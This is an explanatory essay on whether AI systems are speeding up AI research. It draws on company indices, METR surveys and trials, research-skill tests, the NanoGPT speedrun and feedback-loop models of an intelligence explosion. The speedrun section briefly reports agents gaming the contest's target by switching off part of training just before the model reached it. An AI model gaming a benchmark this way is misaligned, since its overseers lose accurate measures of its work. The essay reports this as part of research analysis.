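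Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers research as well as code. By this index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index measures who leads the work, not how quickly it gets done. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none. The staff could then do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work as before. The real figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, since people still have to supervise.

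### Code and experiments per researcher

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. No company would have had an engineer spend that long on them, so they didn't speed up the next model's development by four years.

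OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has similar counts. Until June 2026, the company's research agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher by agent use was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, notes that OpenAI's chart shows this spending near zero in February and rising steeply from late July. He guesses that staff had just got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

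Spending on agents is an input to research, so higher spending shows that researchers are delegating more work but doesn't show that they are discovering more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking compute as a share of all research spending, because this share should rise as AI takes over work from staff. Companies could easily report it from their existing accounts, but it also rises when a company buys more chips for the same experiments. Another OpenAI figure, experiments per active experimenter, has the same problem. It reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a great deal.

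#### If only the coding gets faster

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and coding accounts for 40 of them. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 4 days and the project takes 64, so the whole project goes about 1.6 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the other 60 days would remain, so faster coding alone could never make the project more than 1.67 times faster.

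| Speed of coding | Length of project | Speed of project | Coding's share of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 days | 1 | 40% |
| 2 times faster | 80 days | 1.25 | 25% |
| 10 times faster | 64 days | 1.56 | 6% |
| 100 times faster | 60.4 days | 1.66 | 0.7% |

If a project involves 40 days of coding, making coding ten times faster saves 36 days, but a second tenfold gain saves less than four. This follows from Amdahl's law: the parts of a task that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. For example, Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) similarly reports that agents in one run wrote more notes on the first day than the researchers could read in a week.

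Experiments can delay research even when no person is involved. In *Athanor* (2026), agents spent four days working on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one. They spent 3.6% of their session time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish, so even infinitely fast reasoning would have saved less than 4% of the time.

The arithmetic assumes that researchers keep doing the same project. If code takes almost no effort to write, they may choose better projects or run a careful test that used to be too much trouble, and they could gain more than the table indicates. Agents could also reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments, so that researchers need fewer. Counting code can't measure either gain.

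### What researchers say they gain

People who use AI every day can at least judge its effect on their whole job, not just on the code. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked only about the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes. It still expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

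A larger survey by METR (2026) suggests that estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, estimated AI's effect on their work. The median estimate was three times for how much faster they completed tasks, but only 1.4 to 2 times for how much more valuable their work was, depending on which of three versions of the value question they answered.

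The gap makes sense if AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart of her data in an hour instead of two working days. She has done that task 16 times faster, but without AI she would have looked at a plain table and moved on, so her project has gained very little. METR considers value more relevant to AI progress than speed, and recommends that AI companies ask about it.

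There are good reasons to distrust the answers to both questions. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know its earlier work on how badly people judge their productivity, reported lower gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains.

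### Controlled trials

METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In early 2025, tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had saved them time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

The trial ended in June 2025, and the tools have improved greatly since, so its result is out of date. It is still a reason to be cautious about the surveys, because it shows that skilled people can misjudge even whether the tools speed them up or slow them down.

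METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, it cut task time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, these are speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, but both intervals include no effect.

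METR is right not to take these figures at face value. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Some people refused to join, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people AI would help most. Some developers also worked on something else while their AI agents ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably helped more than these figures suggest but calls the data very weak evidence of how much.

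Random assignment is still the best way to isolate AI's effect, but the late-2025 trial is weak because of the developers and tasks it left out. Even a perfect version would measure only how long open-source developers spend on software tasks, not progress at a company where experiments take days and chips are scarce.

### Tests of research skill

Scoring AI on a research task also avoids relying on people's guesses. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

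Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up of real training. The result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and experts have worked for years on the code that trains frontier models. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same test is better evidence. It shows that models have become much better at problems where someone else sets the goal and the score is based on running time.

#### Choosing what to try next

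Research also requires judgement about which experiment to run. Anthropic tested models' judgement on 129 real sessions in which one of its researchers had taken a detour. It showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It rated Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

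The test favours the model because Anthropic picked moments where it knew the person could have done better. In 127 other moments, where the person's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore suggests that Claude could catch a fair number of the mistakes Anthropic's researchers make, if they knew when to ask, but not that it chooses better than they do.

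In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models with people more evenly, using eight new research tasks such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model or human expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced graphics processor (GPU). The 24 experts had no AI help in designing experiments, and the best expert attempt on each task set the standard.

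The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 GPU hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. On these tasks, then, a current model chooses experiments better than good researchers. A gain like this could help in a project like the one in *Athanor*, where nearly all the time is spent waiting for results.

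Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores, ignoring how much compute they used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends come from the same runs. They can differ partly because scores usually level off as a run goes on. If an expert's score barely rises in the last 20 hours, a model that is only slightly better can reach that score in half the time and get a multiplier of 2.

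The tasks also suit agents well because they give quick feedback, their results are easy to check, and somebody has already chosen the problem. At a laboratory, people also have to choose the problem, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one.

#### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence comes from its researchers' everyday requests rather than a benchmark, so it is more realistic than the tests above. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and success rates generally rose between January and July.

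Over the last six months, people had to step in to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so tasks lasting several days probably took even more help. High-level planning accounts for very little of what the agents write. The company says its people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

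"Intern" is a fair word for these agents, because an intern can save a researcher days of work but also needs instruction, checking and correction. How much this speeds up a project depends on the time the researcher spends on those tasks, which OpenAI doesn't report. OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it gives no figure for the overall pace and expects it to grow more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments.

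### Advances without human help

The most direct evidence is improvements that AI systems found by themselves and that researchers then adopted. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) collect several in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, including some found by AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent from 2025. Google reported that AlphaEvolve made one piece of the software for training its Gemini models 23% faster and found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on his own code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by around 11%. Karpathy hadn't found these changes himself, but he didn't consider them ground-breaking research.

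Successes like these are hard to generalise from, because people rarely publish the attempts that failed. It helps to choose the problem before the study begins. In one such study by Anthropic, agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

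*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research tasks without scoring rules. The study gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute for each question. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results and rejected both.

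Two papers are a very small sample, and the agents mostly ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. The contrast with the safety project is still informative. Agents in that project could try something, see the score and try again, while agents given an open-ended question first had to work out what would count as an answer.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

None of these studies compares what agents and people achieve with the same budget on a problem experts have already worked hard on. METR found a suitable problem in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. At least one of their inventions, a training method called Muon, is now used to train much larger models.

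Agents had already contributed to a few of the records. METR (2026) classified the first 77 by originality and found four that the contest credits to an AI agent together with a person. All four were real improvements, but shallow or moderate ones. Four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and many recent records by people were also shallow or moderate. Nobody knows how much the human partners contributed or how many attempts failed.

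METR (2026) therefore ran its own agents in July 2026. To compare them with people, it first estimated what human progress costs. Two of the contest's most productive members had spent about 142 hours on six improvements totaling 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR had an AI model read all the records and estimate the effort behind them, then raised those estimates to match the members' own accounts. The result was about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

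These costs barely rose as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's terms, β was close to zero, so improvements weren't getting harder to find. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range, and one contestant told it that there were fewer ideas left to try.

METR then gave agents the 78th record, which trained the model in about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days with 32 GPUs. The main result for each AI model is its expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people do on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

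- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR ran their code again. They had chased random variation in the timings, and their horizons were zero.
- GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300.
- Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300.

At METR's estimated rate, people would have achieved a gain of about 4% for $10,000. The agents' gains equal one or two typical human contributions to the contest, on which people have spent an estimated $250,000 worth of effort. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes exploited the contest's target, for example by switching off part of the training just before the model reached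 it.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The 1% and 1.5% gains don't depend on that estimate, so they are the firmer result. They are also small.

Better tools might change this. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' cost, and METR thinks its agents wasted many of them, though it doubts that a more efficient set-up would find much larger gains. The age of the models is a bigger concern. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which are newer than the models in the study, and even stronger models have come out since. METR also measured agents working alone, whereas most researchers work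 with them. Even so, the speedrun is the best evidence available on autonomous research, because the agents had to improve on code that experts had already optimised.

### Picking the low apples

The agents made most of their gains early, for little money, and then slowed down. Cunningham and Shetty compare this to picking apples. A cheap robot picks low apples faster than a person does, but it can't reach the high ones, so a second robot of the same height is almost no use once the low apples are gone.

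In their model, the share of apples left on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, and the second covers the high ones. λ is the share of apples that the agent can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are how quickly each finds unpicked apples for a given amount of money. Agents appear only in the first term, so spending more on them does not help find the high apples.

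Take a tree of 100 apples, with 30 low enough for the agent. For one week of a researcher's pay, a researcher picks about a tenth of whatever is left. The agent finds low apples ten times as fast for the same money. Starting from a full tree, they would pick:

| Spending, in weeks of a researcher's pay | Agent alone | Researcher alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10 |
| 3.4 | 29 | 29 |
| 7 | 30 | 50 |

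The agent's expenditure horizon is 3.4 weeks. Two runs of the agent would not replace nearly seven weeks of human work, because the second run would find only one apple.

A sensible laboratory would stop using the agent well before that. In this example, after about 1.35 weeks' worth of spending, when the agent has picked 22 apples, the money does more good if spent on people. A researcher would have needed 2.5 weeks to pick that many, so the agent has saved a little over a week. From then on, the researcher picks a tenth of the remaining apples each week, the same percentage as without the agent.

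Most models of AI research assume that AI either multiplies what people can do or replaces them, and in both cases a better AI makes progress permanently faster. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead causes a jump, and then progress returns to the human pace until the next generation arrives. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur together in practice because companies release new models so often. Progress could then look fast and steady on a chart.

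The speedrun only partly fits this picture. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still finding improvements after spending thousands of dollars. Each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same gain, so returns were diminishing but had not reached zero. The picture also leaves out the help that AI gives people and the possibility that new low apples will grow. A human discovery like Muon may create some, because somebody then has to tune it.

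Agents could still start a self-sustaining acceleration in this model if the apples they pick make the next generation taller, and the apples that generation picks add even more height to the one after. In terms of METR's time horizon, Cunningham and Shetty say that each doubling has to improve the agents' research enough to cause more than one further doubling. Whether this happens depends on how many unpicked apples hang just above the current robot's reach. They suspect that more of these are in work such as prompting, where trying an idea is cheap, than in the main training run, where a full-scale test is expensive.

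### A high level of help and a rising rate of progress

The other possibility is that AI multiplies what people can do. A large multiplier would make progress fast, but the multiplier would have to be rising to make progress accelerate.

Suppose a laboratory's staff could improve its algorithms by 10% a year without AI. If AI makes them four times as productive, and that multiple stays the same, they improve the algorithms by 40% a year. That is rapid progress with a constant growth rate. Now suppose a second laboratory has the same 10% baseline, but AI makes its staff 1.1 times as productive in the first year, 1.3 times in the second and 1.6 times in the third. Its growth rises from 11% to 13% and then 16%. Progress is accelerating only at the second laboratory, even though AI helps its staff much less.

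METR's survey also gives a rough estimate of how the uplift is changing. The median respondent to the question about value recalled an uplift of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. If unassisted growth is again 10%, growth with AI would be 13%, then 20%, then 25%, a rise of about half in the first year and a quarter in the second. So even if we believe these answers, they describe an acceleration that the respondents expect to weaken.

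The unassisted pace may not stay at 10% either. If improvements got harder to find and that pace fell to 6.5%, growth would stay at 13% even if uplift rose from 1.3 to 2.

A rising uplift may also come from bigger budgets rather than feedback, because developers trained the 2026 models with more compute and staff than the 2025 ones. The same applies to the three-month doubling in *TasteVal*, which tracks how well successive models choose experiments but not how much of each model's improvement came from earlier models' research.

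## Whether the feedback is strong enough today

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI already contributes enough to its own development to make acceleration self-sustaining. They concluded that it does not, but that its contribution is growing. By their estimate, the core loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms, has slightly more than half the strength it needs.

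To sustain an acceleration, the core loop has to be stronger than β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find. Nobody has measured either of them directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as three factors that must multiply to more than 1:

return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff numbers and the compute for experiments, so the return is about 1. For comparison, Jones's figures for computer chips give a return of 5.

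The last factor is 6.5, the number of ECI points that come with each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the ECI as much as an equal gain in compute does.

There is almost no data on the middle factor, so they work out how large it would have to be. They get 1/6.5, or 0.154, which they round to 15% more research effort for each ECI point. (0.154 is a difference in logarithms, so the exact rise is nearer 17%.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

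They then use Anthropic's staff survey to guess the actual figure. AI gave engineers no clear uplift when the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code in February 2025. Staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Spread evenly over those 16 points, a fourfold uplift is 9% per point, compounded, or 0.087 in natural logarithms. The product is therefore 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. It would reach 1 only if the uplift over those 16 points were almost twelvefold.

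In this model, AI can speed up progress a great deal even when the product is only 0.56. If a company keeps adding staff and compute at its usual rate, every 1% of progress from these inputs leads to a further 0.56% through feedback, then another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Capability would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback. But the feedback only multiplies the progress from outside inputs, so progress would slow if staff and compute stopped growing.

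### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Published estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for all stages of development, and the choice of estimate alone can reverse the conclusion. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort still triples, the return to research is ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1. The same fourfold uplift then gives a product of about 1.2, above the threshold.

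| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 12-fold | 1.01 | 1.65 | 2.12 |

With a fourfold uplift, the product reaches 1 when efficiency grows about sevenfold a year. That rate is plausible, because the threefold figure covers only the main training run, while the calculation includes staff and compute used for every stage of development. An efficiency estimate for all stages would match those inputs better, and it would raise the product.

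The fourfold uplift, by contrast, is too high for the formula, because Anthropic's staff were judging only their own output. The formula needs the rise in the company's whole research effort, which is about 1.6-fold if staff account for a third of that effort. The product is then 0.19, and still only 0.40 with tenfold growth in efficiency. This correction may go too far, because AI can also save compute by choosing better experiments, as the *TasteVal* results suggest.

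The calculation also mixes two models. The survey is about Mythos Preview, but the 16-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Opus 4.8's. The product would be 0.69 if Mythos Preview's lead were 13 points and 0.47 if it were 19 points.

Spending data would provide a check that doesn't rely on self-reports. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input roughly reflects how much that input matters. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the share spent on running AI researchers by the value of a better model compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 imply that one ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. If AI researchers took up 10% of research spending, each point would add 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the product would be only 0.1 to 0.2. Even with the 30% estimate, AI researchers would have to take up more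 than half of research spending for the product to reach 1.

AI companies don't publish that share, but it is probably rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. As the share grows, each new model matters more to research, which strengthens the feedback loop. But running agents also counts as research effort. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year but efficiency isn't, the return to research has fallen below 1.

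An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first ten points raised the uplift from 1 to 1.5, and the last six raised it from 1.5 to 4. The product would be 0.26 over the first ten points and 1.06 over the last six, but the average would still be 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

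METR's survey of technical workers suggests the opposite. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, the median answers about the value of their work imply a product of about 0.2 for the year to March 2026, and 0.1 for the year after. But most respondents don't work at AI companies, and the second figure is based on their expectations.

These inputs are too uncertain for us to rule out that the loop has already passed the threshold. But that would require either that efficiency is growing quickly and the uplift extends to most of the research, or that the uplift has risen sharply with the latest models.

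### METR's investigation of Anthropic

More recently, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

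The public ECI record shows no such change, but METR also counted models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and was otherwise steady.

If METR is right, feedback has begun to visibly affect progress, but the loop may not have passed the threshold. METR ruled out faster growth in compute, but compute was still growing. With growing inputs, a product of 0.56 could eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast, so a doubling is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. It is also compatible with a loop that has recently passed the threshold and is only starting to run away.

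Staff polls seem to support the second possibility. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cunningham and colleagues' formula requires an almost twelvefold uplift for a gain of 16 ECI points, but a model 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet would need about 22-fold. The doubling since Mythos 5 would meet the condition only if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, and the ECI doesn't cover unreleased models.

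METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered them with little effort and a gain for individuals isn't the same as a gain for the company. Its main estimate has weaknesses too. Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in general. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look larger than it is.

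Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that the company removed the details because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

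### If AI did all the research

Some widely cited results are much more favourable to an intelligence explosion, but they apply to a future in which AI does all the research.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether software would improve faster and faster if AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. They answer by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has had to grow.

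Eth and Davidson start from two estimates for language models. The compute needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, although cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain some of this. They estimate a halving time of six months for both training and running, so efficiency grows fourfold a year.

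The rate of improvement varies widely in other fields. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months in image recognition and every four to six months in translation. In a broader study, nearly half of the kinds of algorithm hardly improved. Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models and conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the return to research is then above 1. Today that isn't enough to sustain an acceleration, because the other two factors multiply to only 0.56. But if AI did all the research, halving the compute it needs would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort would then rise in proportion to efficiency, so the other two factors would multiply to 1, and any return above 1 would sustain an acceleration.

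If efficiency grows fourfold a year and research effort grows threefold, the return is 1.26. The product is 0.71 today and would be 1.26 after full automation. The loop can therefore be too weak now and strong enough later, even if improvements stay just as hard to find.

Eth and Davidson use the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort, which leaves out the growth in compute for experiments. If we include that compute, effort has grown faster, so the estimated return to effort is lower.

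Experiments could also slow progress after automation. Suppose they make up half of research effort and stop getting cheaper. Doubling the number of AI researchers would raise total effort only 1.4-fold, and the return to research would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments cheaper in the past and could continue to do so. They make the same argument about training runs, which could otherwise delay each new generation by months.

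#### The six-year singularity

The simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches a singularity within six years also assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that growth becomes explosive when every dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

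In their model, if AI automated 8% of tasks in every sector, the economy's long-run growth rate would double, and 13% would be enough for explosive growth. Hardware research matters most, because the difficulty of finding improvements has risen much more slowly there than in other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of goods and services.

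The 13% threshold applies to every sector, from chip design to ordinary production, so the fact that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development does not show that AI has passed it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

The threshold is also low because the model lets rapid growth in automated tasks make up for slow growth in the rest. In an economy that needs every task, the tasks only people can do would hold back total output. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but the six-year figure leaves them out. They show that explosive growth is still possible with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They call their analysis "a statement about possibility" and note that just above the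 threshold, output could take many decades to go to infinity.

Ord argues that recent economic models make singular growth look easier to achieve than it is. If a round of feedback always takes at least a few weeks, the simulated economy could grow enormously in six years, but it wouldn't reach a singularity.

### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts the product at 0.1 to 0.2, well below Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56. But their formula gives the same range under either of two plausible assumptions: that AI has raised total research effort only 1.3- to 1.6-fold, or that AI researchers take up about 10% of research spending.

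Much of Naam's evidence concerns how little AI research AI can do without help. In OpenAI's records of its own researchers' requests, even on the shortest tasks, which would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents completed only 86% without someone stepping in. Their 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was also about 15 minutes. Based on the ECI score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Naam would expect an 80% time horizon of about four hours on METR's tests, 16 times as long. He grants that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but thinks the gap is too big for that to explain. He also points out that in Anthropic's index, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

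These figures are good evidence that full automation is some way off. They are weaker evidence about how strong the feedback is, because an agent can save a lot of time without working alone. If an agent does work that would have taken a researcher eight hours, and the researcher spends half an hour correcting it, the task counts as needing human help, but the researcher has still saved seven and a half hours.

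Naam also argues that the agents' success rate in July was about the same as the average for the first seven months of the year. OpenAI interprets the same records as showing a general rise. Even a flat rate could hide progress if researchers gave newer models harder tasks of the same length.

Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, lists two more of his arguments. One is that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. That was a fair reading of the public data in September, but METR's report on Anthropic has weakened it. The other is diminishing returns: each gain in AI capability would speed up research less than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support this with evidence that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the threshold already includes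 rising difficulty, as β, and the core loop can still be stronger.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's role in research could change suddenly. He points to mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in 2026. He expects the same combination of persistence and broad ability to work in AI research. The comparison is strongest for problems with a quick, reliable test, such as making code run faster. Naam himself expects superhuman AI in fields like these. The comparison is weaker for ideas that need a full training run to check, because that takes far more computing power than checking a formal proof.

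### Warnings and forecasts

Many experts think the feedback could soon become much stronger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* appeared in the same month as Naam's essay, and its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper argues that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI. It says preliminary evidence suggests that the resulting feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate.

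They define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less, so a large enough one-off jump would qualify even if the pace never rose again. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold and λ were 0.5, research would at first go about 32 times as fast, and three years of progress would take just over a month. This ignores any shortage of compute for experiments, which could make the jump much smaller.

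Their evidence about the present mostly concerns how much research AI already does, including Anthropic's 26%. It supports their warning that automation is advancing quickly, but it doesn't measure how much a better model raises research effort. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on the paper, they accept that limited hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. They call for governments to prepare, which makes sense even if an explosion is far from certain.

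Forecasters were more doubtful a year earlier. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, participants estimated the chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put it at 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 8%. If effective compute normally grows 13-fold a year, a threefold acceleration means growth of about 2,200-fold a year.

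METR's later finding at Anthropic makes those forecasts look low. The ECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so a doubling of pace on a similar index is about halfway to a threefold acceleration, with more than two years left. But the finding covers only one company, and the speedup could be as low as 1.3 times. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review on the blog thezvi of reactions to the METR report, says that many people now expect advanced AI sooner but warns that some are overreacting. It puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

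Even a threefold acceleration wouldn't show that the loop had passed the threshold, because a product of about 0.67 would eventually produce one if staff and compute kept growing at their usual rates.

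## What could weaken or end a self-sustaining acceleration

Loop strength can fall back below the threshold of 1 after passing it, because it depends on elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues expect to change as AI improves. In an earlier example, a core loop of 0.56 and a β of 0.5 gave a loop strength of 1.06. If the core loop then weakened by an eighth, to 0.49, the loop strength would drop to just below 1. The growth rate would peak at that point and then fall.

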